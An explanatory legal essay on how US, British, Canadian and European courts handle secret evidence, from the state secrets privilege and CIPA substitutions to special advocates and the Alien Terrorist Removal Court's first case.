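Since 2009, Justice Department policy has told officials not to claim the state secrets privilege to hide wrongdoing or avoid embarrassment. The policy is worth having, but the department applies it to its own clients. Courts sometimes reject a claim, usually because the supposed secret is already public. The ACLU brief cites a 2020 decision about Iran's link to roadside bombs in two attacks, where the general link was already on the official public record. It also cites a 2008 decision about whether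 travellers were on a watchlist, after officials had repeatedly stopped them at the border.

### Courts and secret material since 2025

In *TikTok v. Garland*, TikTok challenged a law that required its Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned in the United States. The government filed classified evidence that TikTok and its lawyers could not see. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the law and said it had relied only on the public record. Justice Gorsuch wrote separately that he was glad of this, since secret evidence in court raises obvious constitutional concerns.

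Ignoring the secret filings was fair to TikTok in one respect, because it lost on evidence it could answer. The justices could ignore them only because the public record contained a reason they found sufficient, which was the amount of data the app could collect on its American users. They gave substantial weight to the government's judgement about how China might use that data, so they probably still placed some trust in knowledge the government had not disclosed.

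In the drone maker DJI's case, the government gave no such public reason for one essential finding. The Pentagon must publish a yearly list of "Chinese military companies" operating in the United States, and listed companies cannot contract with the Defense Department. The Secretary of Defense listed DJI in January 2025 based on findings that it knowingly received help from the Chinese government through efforts initiated by the country's military planning apparatus, and that it contributed to China's defence industrial base. DJI received a report explaining the decision, but the Secretary had blacked out every word of the section on its contribution except the heading.

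In the DJI case, the government wanted to use secret material against the company and did not make a state secrets claim. A statute allowed it to give the full report to the judge privately, without DJI present. *Judge May Review Classified DOD Evidence In DJI Drone Case* (Foretek, 2025) reported that in July 2025 the trial judge said he might need to see the full version. In September he upheld the listing without reading it, although it was available to him. He relied instead on arguments by the government's lawyers and on facts from other parts of the report.

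On 14 August 2026 the federal appeal court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, reversed that part of his decision. In *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*, Judge Garcia (2026) applied the *Chenery* principle, a general rule of American administrative law that a court must judge an agency's decision by the agency's own reasons, not by better ones its lawyers supply afterwards. Garcia asked readers to imagine that the blacked-out reasoning had nothing to do with the facts the lawyers were now citing. A court that had not read the reasoning could not know whether that was the case.

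The appeal court declined to read the classified version and sent the case back to the trial judge, who may now examine it and may decide whether DJI or its lawyers should get some form of access. DJI lost its other arguments. The court upheld the finding about government help on public evidence, mainly a news article about the subsidies and tax breaks that came with an official recognition DJI had received. DJI also failed to show that it had a right to advance notice. Its only argument was that the listing had shut it out of its chosen business, but it still led the market. In a similar case about the same list, Garcia (2026) wrote for a panel that ruled for Hesai, another Chinese company, on due process grounds.

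Under the DJI decision, a judge may not avoid the secret evidence by accepting a public substitute that may not match it. The decision does not require judges to read every secret file. The government could have avoided the problem by publishing a reason that stood up without the classified material.

### The deportation flights

The most prominent recent privilege claim ended without a ruling on whether it was valid. On 15 March 2025, Judge James Boasberg ordered the government not to remove a group of Venezuelans under the Alien Enemies Act, a 1798 wartime law. Two planes were already in the air, and hours later the government handed the passengers to El Salvador. Boasberg then began asking what had happened.

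The government's position on secrecy kept changing, as Judge Boasberg recounted in *J.G.G. v. Donald J. Trump* (2025), a case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. At the first hearing, the government's lawyer offered to give details in private but had none to give when Boasberg cut off the public line. Two days later, another lawyer refused to share anything even with the judge alone and would not say whether the information was classified. The government then conceded that it would answer in private if ordered. Boasberg asked five questions about flight times and passenger numbers. The government did not answer them. It first told him that officials were considering the state secrets privilege, then submitted a statement from a local immigration officer who understood that cabinet secretaries were discussing it.

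The government formally claimed the state secrets privilege on 24 March, with sworn statements by three cabinet officials, according to *Administration invokes state secrets privilege to shield info on deportation flights* (Faulders and Charalambous, 2025). The officials argued that disclosure would make foreign governments less willing to cooperate and help gang members avoid capture. But senior officials had already reposted a video of the planes arriving, and the ACLU pointed out in its brief that the video showed the airline's name and a tail number, from which anyone could trace the route. The ACLU also objected that the officials had not described any additional harm from telling one judge in private.

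In April 2025 Boasberg wrote that he was "exceedingly doubtful" that the privilege applied. He did not decide whether it did, because he no longer needed the answers. The government did not dispute that it had handed over the passengers after his order, and he found probable cause for criminal contempt on that basis. He left open whether he would return to the privilege later.

The litigation since then has concerned his power to investigate. A divided appeal panel ordered him to stop in April 2026. Judge Rao (2026), in *In re Donald J. Trump*, reasoned that his original order was too unclear to support a contempt charge and that his inquiry intruded on high-level deliberations about national security. The D.C. Circuit's *In re Donald J. Trump* order (2026) of 22 June granted a rehearing by the full court. Boston 25 News' *Appeals court weighs fate of judge's contempt probe* describes the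 hearing on 29 September, where most of the questions seemed sceptical of the government. The court had not ruled by early December.

The government made a similar claim in the case of Kilmar Abrego Garcia, whom it had wrongly deported to El Salvador. In May 2025 Judge Paula Xinis called its explanation inadequate and compared it to "take my word for it", according to The Journal's *Judge: US claim of state secrets privilege in Kilmar Abrego Garcia case is 'inadequate'* (2025). She had still not ruled when she unsealed other records in the case, The Baltimore Banner reported. The government brought him back in June 2025, and she set aside the question of contempt. Talking Points Memo's *Judge Urges Congress to Intervene After Brutal ICE Arrest and Deportation* notes that she returned to it in December 2026.

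To their credit, neither judge simply accepted the government's word. But an unresolved secrecy claim can still benefit the party that makes it, because the information stays secret while the argument continues.

### Signs of a weak test

Someone who cannot read the secret material can still examine how the court dealt with the claim. Each of the following is a reason to trust the result less, though none proves that a claim was false.

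- The sworn statement would fit almost any document. A useful one connects particular information to a particular harm.
- The official who signed it had not personally considered the material, or the court accepted a classification marking as proof of danger.
- The government treated disclosure to a judge as if it were publication, and nobody asked about a redacted copy or access for a cleared lawyer.
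- The statement did not deal with what officials had already made public.
- The material was central to the case and the judge did not read it, or read it with help only from the side that wanted it kept secret.
- The court dismissed the whole lawsuit without explaining, at least in general terms, why the remaining evidence could not support a trial.
- The government's account of what was secret, or from whom, changed as the judge's questions became more specific.

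## Replacing classified evidence in a criminal trial

In a civil case, a successful secrecy claim usually hurts the person suing. A criminal case is different because the government chose to bring it and the defendant may go to prison. The Supreme Court held in *Jencks v. United States* (1957) that prosecutors who withhold evidence the defence needs must be prepared to drop the case.

That rule gave some defendants a bargaining tool, which lawyers call graymail. A former intelligence officer could say that his defence required him to describe secret operations in open court, and prosecutors might drop the charges to avoid it. Sometimes the threat was a bluff, but a person accused of running an unauthorised operation may need the documents that show who authorised it.

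According to the legislative history in the CIA's *Classified Information Criminal Trial Procedures Act*, judges normally ruled on evidence as it came up during trial, so the government could not know beforehand which secrets a prosecution would expose. This problem arose in spy cases and in cases about official wrongdoing, such as the prosecution of three former FBI leaders.

The U.S. *Classified Information Procedures Act* of 1980, or CIPA, moved most of these rulings to before the trial. Courts treat it as a set of procedures for handling an existing privilege, as an overview on the Federation of American Scientists website explains. The act gave the government no new right to withhold information.

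### From discovery to appeal

Section 4 concerns classified material that prosecutors would normally have to hand over in discovery. They can ask the judge for permission to delete items, to give the defence a summary, or to admit the facts that the material would tend to prove. For example, the government may have intercepted a call in which a courier complains that the defendant refused to carry a package. Deleting the item would leave the defence with no information about the call. A summary could report the complaint without revealing how the government learned of it. An admission would concede that the defendant refused.

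The government can make this request to the judge in private and without the defence present (in camera and ex parte). In *United States v. Lemma*, a 2025 espionage case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, Judge John Bates set out the test that judges there apply. They ask whether the discovery rules cover the information, whether the claim of privilege is "colorable" (plausible on its face), and whether the information would at least help the defence. The defendant must prove that the information is discoverable and helpful without having seen it, although the judge is supposed to give the defendant the benefit of the doubt on helpfulness.

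Bates noted that his appeal court had never decided whether a judge may withhold information that would help the defence but that the Constitution does not require prosecutors to disclose. Courts disagree about whether a department head must personally claim the state secrets privilege in a criminal case, as in a civil one, and Bates thought this was not required.

Section 5 covers secrets that the defence wants to reveal, including those a former official remembers. The defendant must first give notice and wait for a ruling. Under the text published by the U.S. Congress, if the defendant fails to do so, the judge may exclude the information and forbid the defence to question witnesses about it. Notice makes graymail harder, but prosecutors also learn part of the defence's plan from it.

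The government can then ask for a section 6 hearing, which the judge may have to close to the public. Both sides argue whether each item is relevant and admissible, and the judge rules on each in writing. If an item is admissible, the government can propose a substitution, either a summary or an admission, in place of the original. The judge must accept the substitution if it gives the defendant "substantially the same ability to make his defense".

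How well a substitution works depends on what the defence needs to prove. An admission that a warehouse was empty on a certain day is as good as a satellite photograph showing it. But if the defence needs to prove that an informant lied to escape prison, a summary that leaves out the informant's name and history is nearly useless.

When the judge rejects every proposed substitution, the attorney general can still forbid disclosure. The judge must then dismiss the indictment unless that would not serve the interests of justice. In that case, the judge can choose a lesser penalty that matches what the defence has lost, such as dismissing some of the charges, deciding the disputed issue against the government, or striking a witness's testimony.

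Section 7 lets the government appeal immediately when a judge orders disclosure, penalizes it for refusing to disclose, or denies a protective order. The U.S. Congress required appeal courts to treat these cases as urgent. If the trial has already begun, it stops, and the appeal court must hear argument within four working days and decide within four more. A defendant who loses a ruling normally has to wait until after conviction to appeal. The difference has some justification, since disclosure is irreversible, but it means that normally only the government can get a judge's mistakes corrected early.

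The defendant's position is much stronger under section 6 than under section 4. At a section 6 hearing, defence lawyers usually know what information is in dispute, and the government can lose its case by refusing to disclose it. Under section 4, the government can withhold an item without penalty if the judge finds that it would not help the defence, and the defence may never learn that the item existed.

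### The witnesses in *Moussaoui*

The prosecution of Zacarias Moussaoui shows how much work a substitution can take. In August 2001, American officers arrested Moussaoui, an al Qaeda member who had taken flight lessons in Oklahoma, for an immigration violation. After the September 11 attacks, prosecutors charged him with six conspiracies and sought the death penalty on four. He said he belonged to a different operation, planned for later. The United States then captured several men who knew the September 11 plot well, and his lawyers wanted their testimony.

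Judge Leonie Brinkema ordered the government to let the defence question three of these men by video from an undisclosed location. The government refused and offered written statements instead, which she found inadequate. Prosecutors did not oppose dismissal of the indictment, because it was the surest way to get the dispute before an appeal court quickly. Brinkema chose a narrower penalty, ruling out a death sentence and barring any evidence or argument that Moussaoui had taken part in the September 11 attacks or known about them.

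In *United States v. Moussaoui* (2004), the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed with the trial judge that the government had to produce the witnesses or accept a penalty, and that the statements it had offered in place of their testimony were inadequate. One set omitted information that helped Moussaoui and included a damaging inference that the witness had not made. But the court thought an adequate substitution was possible, so it cancelled the penalty and gave instructions for preparing the substitution. Although CIPA does not cover access to witnesses, the court borrowed its standard. The aim was to put Moussaoui as nearly as possible in the position he would have been in with the testimony.

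The available material was already some distance from the witnesses' own words. Officials had written up the witnesses' answers in secret reports for the military and intelligence services, keeping only what had intelligence value. For the court case, the government extracted the parts about Moussaoui and September 11 into summaries, which the defence received. The court ordered the following steps:

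1. Defence lawyers choose passages from the summaries that they may want the jury to hear.
2. Prosecutors can object, or ask for more of the text where the chosen passage would mislead the jury on its own.
3. The judge rules on the objections and compiles the passages, keeping the exact words of the summaries as far as possible. Security may require false names for some people or places.
4. Only the defence can put the result in evidence, and it may decide not to.
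5. The judge tells the jury that the witnesses would say this if called, that they made the statements over weeks or months, and that the circumstances support the statements' reliability. The jury also learns that the prosecution team had some input into the process.

The court's own examples of step 2 are secret, so this one is invented. Suppose a summary says, "The witness never told Moussaoui the date. The witness thinks he guessed it." The defence can use the first sentence alone, and prosecutors cannot insist on adding the second, because it is speculation and does not explain the first. If the summary instead says that the witness never told Moussaoui the date because the two had never met, prosecutors can insist on including the reason. Without it, jurors might think the witness had deliberately kept the plan from him.

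The court first ruled in April 2004, believing that prosecutors had no part in the process. In May the government wrote to say that members of the prosecution team had supplied information. The court found that this had not been unfair to Moussaoui, but it amended its ruling so that the defence could submit questions too. Officials were free to ignore these questions, and the prosecution team was not allowed to see them.

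Judge Roger Gregory dissented from this remedy. The most important question for the death penalty was whether Moussaoui took part in the attacks or knew about them beforehand, and the defence could not put it to the people who knew. Jurors could not watch the witnesses answer. Gregory also worried about the reports themselves, since an answer that cleared Moussaoui but had no intelligence value might never have reached the prosecutors, let alone the defence. The majority called this unlikely and said it had no evidence that the government held such material. Gregory replied that it was a mystery how the court could ever have such evidence under these conditions. He was right, and the same difficulty arises whenever only one side can see the material, because a lack of evidence means little when nobody independent has been able to look.

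Moussaoui pleaded guilty, so a jury heard the statements only at his sentencing trial in 2006. The statement from Khalid Shaikh Mohammed, the main planner of the attacks, was 58 pages long, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Moussaoui trial fills in details of 9/11 plot*. The Los Angeles Times' *Moussaoui Says He Was to Fly 5th Plane* reported that Moussaoui testified, over his lawyers' protests, that he was supposed to fly a fifth plane into the White House. The court then heard Mohammed's statement, which described Moussaoui as too "problematic" to join the hijackers and said he was being prepared for a second wave of attacks. A week later the jury found Moussaoui eligible for the death penalty, but in May it chose life in prison.

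The substitution gave the jury the most important fact for the defence, even though the defendant was contradicting it. Nobody can say whether live testimony would have persuaded the jury at the earlier stage.

### What a sample of 1.6 million items can show

The judge in *Moussaoui* dealt with a limited set of summaries, whereas the difficulty in *United States v. Merchant* was the volume of material. Asif Merchant, a Pakistani man, admitted that Iran's Revolutionary Guard Corps had recruited him, and he paid $5,000 each to two undercover FBI agents posing as hit men. A jury convicted him of attempted terrorism and murder for hire in March 2026. CBS News' *Man convicted in Iran-backed plot to murder Trump gets 27.5 years in prison* reported his sentencing on 17 November and his lawyer's plan to appeal.

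The trial judge, Eric Komitee, reportedly let the government withhold 1.6 million classified items after reading random samples of them and some specific documents. He could not have read them all, because at one item a minute for 2,000 hours a year, that would have taken more than 13 years.

The size of the samples limits what the judge could learn from them. Suppose the judge reads 300 random items and none would help the defence. If a share *p* of the whole collection is helpful, the chance of drawing 300 unhelpful items is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%. At 95% confidence, up to about 1% of the collection, or 16,000 items, could still be helpful.

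The sample sizes in the table are hypothetical, and each row assumes that the judge found nothing helpful in the sample.

| Items read | Most helpful items that could remain, at 95% confidence | Chance that the sample includes any one given item | Chance of catching at least one helpful item if there are 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | About 16,000 | 0.019% | 1.9% |
| 3,000 | About 1,600 | 0.19% | 17% |
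| 30,000 | About 160 | 1.9% | 85% |

The second column gives a maximum, and the true number could be zero. Random sampling works well for checking a claim about most of a collection, such as that nearly all of it is unrelated to the defendant. But a single document can decide a criminal case, and sampling is very unlikely to find it. To have a 95% chance of including one particular item, the judge would need to read 1.52 million items.

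The specific documents may therefore have been more useful to Merchant than the random ones. A targeted search can find something rare if the searcher knows what to look for and wants to find it, so it would matter a good deal whether the judge or the government picked the specific documents. It would also matter who decided what belonged in the collection, because sampling the collection provides no information about files left out of it.

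### Recognising what would help the defence

The calculation also assumes that a judge recognises every helpful item on reading it. If the judge recognises only half of them and finds none in 300 items, the ceiling doubles to about 32,000.

It can be hard for a judge to recognise which classified items matter, because an item's importance depends on the defence. Merchant testified that he had gone along with the plot under duress, fearing for his wife and child in Iran. Prosecutors answered that there was no evidence of such fear. If there were a classified report on how the Revolutionary Guard treats its recruits' relatives, a judge who expected Merchant to deny the plot might think it irrelevant, while one who knew about the duress claim would probably see its value at once.

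Abraham Lemma's lawyers made this objection in his espionage case, arguing that they could judge the importance of the withheld material better than the court. They asked for the chance to contest the government's request. Bates accepted that the defence was better placed to judge, as the appeal court above him had in an earlier case. But he refused an adversarial hearing, because showing the defence the material to decide whether they should see it would defeat the purpose of withholding it.

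The judge let the defence explain its theory of the case to him ex parte, so that he could read the files with that theory in mind. The government did not object. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia has used this approach since at least 2006, and it largely resolves the complaint that a judge knows nothing about the defence.

This procedure works best when the judge has little to read. Defence lawyers still have to write without knowing what is in the files, so they cannot point out that a date that looks unimportant contradicts a witness. In a case as large as Merchant's, the judge knows the defence's theory but has read only a fraction of the material, and the government, which has the material, has not heard the theory. A judge could ask officials outside the prosecution team to search for particular subjects, although the request itself would reveal something about the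 defence.

Judges can also limit disclosure to members of the defence team who have security clearances, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Protecting Classified Information and the Rights of Criminal Defendants*. But clearance does not entitle a lawyer to see a particular file. The question in a 2025 petition to the U.S. Supreme Court, in the case of a defendant named Hossain, was whether keeping relevant classified information from cleared counsel during an appeal violates a defendant's rights. Even lawyers who get access may be unable to discuss what they read with their client, who is often the person most likely to notice a mistake.

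### The questions English judges ask

English courts face the same difficulty when prosecutors want to protect an informant or a method of surveillance. In the House of Lords' *Regina v. H* (2004), Britain's highest court at the time set out a series of questions for the trial judge:

1. What do prosecutors want to withhold? The judge must consider it in detail.
2. Could it weaken the prosecution's case or strengthen the defence's? If not, it can stay secret.
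3. Would full disclosure create a real risk of serious prejudice to an important public interest? If not, prosecutors must disclose it.
4. Could something less than full disclosure, such as an admission, a summary or an edited document, protect both the public interest and the defence?
5. Is this the least withholding that would protect the public interest?
6. Would the trial as a whole still be fair? If not, the judge must order more disclosure, even if prosecutors then abandon the case.
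7. Is the trial still fair as the evidence comes out and the defence develops?

Much of this resembles CIPA, including the summaries and admissions. But the English test requires a risk of serious prejudice, whereas Bates required only a colourable claim. The last question, which has no express equivalent in CIPA, is also valuable because the judge must reconsider when the defence differs from what everyone expected.

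The defendants in *R v H* were charged with conspiring to supply drugs, and the trial judge wanted a special counsel, a lawyer appointed to represent their interests at the private hearing. The Lords allowed such appointments only when nothing else would make the trial fair, as *Use of Special Counsel as Last Resort Only* summarises. English defendants in serious cases must give the prosecution an outline of their defence before trial. They lose some surprise, but the people who search the files then know what might matter.

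An English judge must consider the material in detail, but sees only the small selection that prosecutors provide. The Court of Appeal's earlier judgment in the case, which appears as The National Archives' *Interlocutory Application, Re*, also described the judge as ruling after viewing the material. But the Lords said that prosecutors need not disclose material that is neutral or damaging to the defendant, and should not bring it to the judge at all. Most of the 1.6 million items in *Merchant* might therefore never have reached an English judge. The duty to consider material in detail seems to rule out sampling what the judge receives, but a random sample of what prosecutors left out would at least give the judge some idea of how reliably they had chosen.

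## Speaking for a person who may not see the evidence

Special counsel are a last resort in English criminal trials but routine in British deportation and anti-terrorism cases, where they are called special advocates. A special advocate has security clearance, reads the secret file on behalf of the person who may not see it, and looks for flaws in it.

### From *Chahal* to the Justice and Security Act

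In 1990 the British Home Secretary decided to deport Karamjit Singh Chahal, a Sikh activist from India, as a threat to national security. Chahal then spent more than six years in detention. He could not appeal to a court. An advisory panel considered his case, but the Home Secretary was free to ignore its advice. Chahal could not have a lawyer before the panel, received only an outline of the allegations, and never learned what the panel advised.

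In *Chahal v United Kingdom* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights held that Britain had denied Chahal a proper judicial review of his detention. The judges accepted that some evidence might have to stay secret, but they did not accept that national security exempted the decision from review by the courts. They pointed to Canada, where they understood that a security-cleared lawyer could question witnesses without the person concerned present.

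Parliament responded in 1997 by creating the Special Immigration Appeals Commission (SIAC), which hears appeals in national security cases. The government can rely on evidence that the appellant never sees, and a special advocate argues against that evidence. Later statutes introduced similar hearings for terrorism suspects under control orders, which imposed restrictions such as curfews on people who had not been convicted.

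The government then tried to use secret evidence without a statute allowing it. Several former Guantánamo prisoners, including Binyam Mohamed, had sued the security services for complicity in their mistreatment. The government wanted to defend itself partly with evidence the men and their lawyers could not see. It settled the claims in 2010, but the Supreme Court still ruled on the question the next year, in *Al Rawi v Security Service*. A majority held that judges had no power to order a hearing with secret evidence in an ordinary civil claim, and that only Parliament could make so large a change.

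The majority saw closed hearings as fundamentally different from public interest immunity. Under the immunity, neither side can use the withheld document, whereas in a closed hearing one side uses it and the other cannot answer it. Lord Kerr also rejected the assumption that a judge who sees everything is bound to reach a fairer result, because evidence that nobody has been able to challenge "may positively mislead".

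Blackwell's theorem, under which extra evidence never hurts a rational decision maker on average, is consistent with his view because it assumes that the decision maker knows how reliable the evidence is. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 30% chance that a man is helping a terrorist group. An informant whom the judge believes to be right nine times in ten says that he is, which raises the judge's estimate to 79%. If the informant has a grudge and is no more reliable than a coin toss, the estimate should have stayed at 30%. The man could perhaps have explained the grudge in a minute, but he does not know that there is an informant.

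Ministers asked Parliament for the power that the Supreme Court had refused them. They argued that public interest immunity removed the documents they needed for their defence, so they had to pay to settle claims they could have won. Closed hearings can also help a claimant, because the judge can rely on a secret document that shows official wrongdoing. Even so, 57 of the 69 special advocates at the time signed a submission against extending the use of closed hearings. Parliament passed the Justice and Security Act in 2013, after the House of Lords insisted that judges should decide when to allow a closed hearing.

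### How a closed material procedure works

Under the 2013 Act and the court rules that go with it, a civil case normally proceeds as follows:

1. **Application.** The government, or occasionally another party, asks for a declaration that the case is suitable for closed material. A minister who applies must first have considered claiming public interest immunity instead. The judge must find that a party would otherwise have to disclose material that would damage national security, and that a declaration would serve the fair and effective administration of justice.
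2. **Meeting the client.** The Attorney General or another government law officer appoints the special advocate, who reads the open documents and talks freely with the excluded person and that person's own lawyers.
3. **The secret file.** Once the government hands over the closed material, the special advocate may not discuss the case with the client without the judge's permission. The client's lawyers can still write to the special advocate, who can only acknowledge the letter.
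4. **Argument about disclosure.** The special advocate tries to get material moved into the open, for instance by showing that it is already public. If the judge finds that disclosure would damage national security, the material must stay closed, however useful it would be to the client. The judge then considers whether the client can have a summary.
5. **The hearing.** Everyone attends the open part. The excluded person and their own lawyers leave for the closed part, where the special advocate questions the government's witnesses.
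6. **The judgments.** The judge gives an open judgment to everyone and, where necessary, a closed one that only the government and the special advocate receive.

If the judge orders disclosure at the fourth step, the government can still refuse. The judge can then stop it from relying on the material or require it to concede a point. The judge can also revoke the original declaration if the case no longer needs a closed hearing.

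The ban on contact with the client does the most damage. If a secret report puts the client at a meeting in Leeds on 3 March, when he was in hospital in Cardiff, the special advocate has no reason to ask him about that date before reading the report, and is not allowed to ask afterwards without the judge's permission. The government gets notice of any request for permission and can object. The request also gives the government an idea of what the other side is thinking, so special advocates have seldom made one.

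The advocates also complain that the government often discloses material late, that they have too little help with large files, and that they have no practical way to call their own witnesses or experts. Skilful questioning may show that the report about Leeds rests on one unreliable source, but it will not produce the hospital records.

The Act required an independent review of its first five years, which ended in June 2018. The government appointed a reviewer only in 2021, choosing the retired High Court judge Sir Duncan Ouseley, who reported in November 2022. The procedure had been fairly rare, with five applications in the first year and roughly a dozen in a typical year after that. Ouseley concluded that it broadly worked as Parliament had intended. Many of his recommendations were practical, such as better support and training for special advocates and easier access to earlier closed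 judgments. The government took more than a year to respond.

Ouseley had long experience of closed cases, so his conclusion deserves some weight. But even a reviewer who reads every closed judgment cannot tell how often the excluded person would have had a good answer, because nobody has put the evidence to that person.

### How much the person must be told

A special advocate can do much more if the client knows roughly what the accusation is. In *A v United Kingdom* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights considered the cases of foreign terrorism suspects whom Britain had detained without trial. The court gave the example of an allegation that a suspect had attended a terrorist training camp at a stated place between stated dates. If he had an alibi or an innocent reason for being there, he could tell the special advocate without seeing the evidence or knowing who had reported him.

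The detainees had too little information to answer other allegations in the case. The government had openly shown that large sums passed through one man's bank account, but it kept the evidence connecting the money to terrorism secret. He could explain where the money came from and still not know what he needed to disprove. An allegation that someone "supports extremists abroad" is even harder to answer, since the person can only deny it.

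A few months later, in *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF (No 3)*, the House of Lords applied this reasoning to control orders. The suspect must know enough about the allegations to give the special advocate effective instructions. Lawyers call this minimum a gist. If the open case consists only of general assertions and the government relies decisively on secret evidence, the hearing is unfair, however strong that evidence looks.

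Lord Hoffmann agreed only because he thought the European judgment left him no choice. He believed it would let dangerous people avoid control orders, since the government sometimes could not give a gist without exposing a source. The risk is real, and the government did revoke AF's own order rather than disclose more to him. But the alternative was to restrict a man's daily life for a reason he could not try to rebut, and the judges could not have known whether he had a rebuttal.

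The right to a gist does not extend to every closed hearing. The Court of Appeal held in 2010 that it does not apply to deportation appeals at SIAC, because the European right to a fair hearing does not cover decisions about deportation. A person facing deportation, as Chahal was, is therefore entitled to less disclosure than a suspect under a curfew, although the system began with *Chahal*. In *Home Office v Tariq* (2011), the Supreme Court also refused to require a gist in every employment case, ruling against an immigration officer who had lost his security clearance and alleged discrimination.

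### Canada and Europe

Canadian ministers used security certificates to detain and deport non-citizens. A judge reviewed the evidence, but nobody with access to it spoke for the detained person. In *Charkaoui v Canada* (2007), the Supreme Court of Canada unanimously held that this procedure was unconstitutional, partly because Britain and an earlier Canadian scheme had protected secrets while still allowing some challenge to the evidence. The Court gave Parliament a year to change the law, and Parliament introduced special advocates.

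The court upheld the new scheme in *Canada v Harkat* (2014), but read strong protections into it. The person must always receive enough information to instruct their own lawyers and guide the special advocates. If that is impossible without harming national security, ministers must withdraw the evidence, even if their case then collapses. Special advocates still need permission to talk to the person after reading the secret file, but judges should normally grant it unless the government shows a real, rather than speculative, risk of a leak. This is better than the British rule because it depends on the harm a particular conversation might do, and some questions, such as one about a date in a three-year period, may reveal almost nothing.

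The Court of Justice of the European Union also required a minimum of disclosure. In *ZZ v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2013), Britain had refused to readmit a man with French and Algerian nationality and told him little about why. The court held that he must in any event learn the essence of the grounds, though the government could keep the supporting evidence secret. The distinction between grounds and evidence is useful but not always clear. If only one other person could have known about a conversation, telling an excluded person that the conversation was the reason reveals the source.

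The European Court of Human Rights has been more flexible. *Regner v Czech Republic* (2017) concerned a defence official who lost his security clearance, never learned the reasons and had no special advocate. By ten votes to seven, the court found no violation, mainly because Czech judges had read the whole file and could examine the reasons.

In *Muhammad and Muhammad v Romania* (2020), the European Court of Human Rights ruled for two Pakistani students whom Romania had expelled for supposed links to terrorism. The authorities had told them which legal provisions applied but not what they were accused of doing, and their lawyers lacked the clearance to read the file. The court said that the less a person is told, the stronger the other safeguards must be, and it found the safeguards in this case too weak.

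The courts disagree about whether review by a careful judge can replace giving the person a gist of the secret evidence. *Regner* suggests that it sometimes can, at least when only a job is at stake. Lord Kerr's objection applies fully to *Regner*, because the Czech judges could check whether the file was consistent but had nobody to tell them what was missing from it.

### America's removal court

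The United States has no general system of special advocates, although its surveillance court can appoint outside advisers. It does have the Alien Terrorist Removal Court, where a lawyer with a security clearance may challenge secret evidence for someone facing deportation. Congress created the court in 1996, but the government did not use it for thirty years. The law professor Steve Vladeck suggests in *The Alien Terrorist Removal Court's First Case* (2026) that doubts about its constitutionality were a large part of the reason.

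The Chief Justice assigns five federal judges to the Alien Terrorist Removal Court. The Justice Department first applies to one of them in secret and must show probable cause that a person is an "alien terrorist" and that an ordinary deportation case would endanger national security. If the judge agrees, a public hearing follows. The government then needs to prove its case only on the balance of probabilities, while immigration courts require "clear and convincing" evidence, as Just Security's *How the Alien Terrorist Removal Court Could Be Good for the U.S. Immigration System* (2026) explains. The definition of a terrorist also includes some spouses and children of people involved in terrorism during the previous five years.

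The court's judges have lifetime appointments, a clear advantage over ordinary deportation, where immigration judges work for the Justice Department. The person can also appeal to the D.C. Circuit. On these grounds, Just Security argues that even this court might protect people better than the immigration courts of 2026.

Lawyers disagree about when the person is entitled to a special attorney who can see and challenge the classified evidence for them. Vladeck reads the statute as requiring one whenever the person is a lawful permanent resident (a "green card" holder). Under a narrower reading, published in Just Security, the statute provides one only if the judge allows the case to proceed without giving the person an unclassified summary. On that reading, a permanent resident with a thin but approved summary could be worse off than one with no summary at all, because nobody on their side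 would be entitled to see the evidence.

### The case of Nazira Haji Zada

The first case began on 15 July 2026, when the Justice Department applied to remove Nazira Haji Zada, a 47-year-old Afghan with a green card who lived in Fort Worth, Texas. The government never charged her with a crime, but her son and son-in-law had pleaded guilty to charges arising from a plan to attack Americans on election day in 2024 in support of Islamic State.

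Chief Judge Joan Ericksen considered the application in a closed hearing the next day and was not satisfied. She asked how Haji Zada's alleged actions fitted the parts of the statute the government relied on, and then wrote that it "could benefit from the opportunity for more thoughtful consideration". The government supplied more material, and FBI agents arrested Haji Zada on 28 July.

At the first public hearing, two days later, the government's lawyer said little more than that the department considered Haji Zada an alien terrorist. According to the journalist Peter Beck in *Dispatch* (2026), Ericksen had to ask him three times to explain the allegations. The lawyer then read out most of an unclassified summary, which accused Haji Zada of pledging loyalty to Islamic State, supporting the plot, and indoctrinating her children while hiding this from her husband. CBS News' *Afghan woman plans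 to fight DOJ efforts to deport her* reports that her lawyer, the federal public defender Matthew Farley, objected that the summary had little more than two paragraphs, some of which repeated what was already public from her son's case.

Most of these allegations would be hard to answer. The summary that the lawyer read out did not explain how she had supported the plot, and she could do little about a pledge of loyalty except deny making it. A separate press release made a more specific claim, that she had signed a contract to sell the family house, supposedly to pay for the attack. Defence lawyers in the criminal case had already said that this claim came from messages her son-in-law had sent to a supposed recruiter, and that he later told the FBI the messages were false. NOTUS's *A Judge Demanded More Info From the U.S. in a Secret Deportation Case* reported that property records show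 the family still owns the house. A court could investigate this answer, although it does not prove that she signed nothing.

The main dispute was over whether Haji Zada's lawyers, the public defenders Farley and Mary Petras, could see the classified evidence. At the time of the hearing, one had a security clearance and the other was still waiting for one. If the court had given them the evidence, they would have owed her a duty, as her own lawyers, that a British special advocate does not owe to the excluded person. But they could not have told her what the evidence contained. Beck notes that a lawyer who did so would face at least ten years in prison.

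Ericksen said she would presume that cleared defence lawyers could see the evidence and would need a "pretty strong reason" to change her mind. The government offered 177 pages of other documents but would not hand over the classified material without a court order. The defence lawyers objected, in a motion quoted in Law & Crime's *'Pillars of due process'* (2026), that they would have to argue for their client's release "completely blind" to evidence that the judge had seen or would see.

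On 10 August Ericksen postponed the release hearing. She ordered the government to set out all the unclassified facts it relied on, so that they could be made public, and to list each classified item separately and explain why showing it to the defence lawyers would be dangerous. The order was sensible because listing the items separately makes the government justify withholding each one.

Haji Zada stayed in jail in the meantime. To be released, she would have had to show that she was unlikely to flee and would not endanger anyone, which is hard without knowing why the government thought she was dangerous. Ericksen wrote in the Alien Terrorist Removal Court's *Order to Confer* (2026), dated 17 August, that no agency of the judiciary seemed to have the authority to supervise Haji Zada if she were released. Ericksen asked both sides to find one that did, set a new hearing for 27 August, and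 left the constitutional challenges for later.

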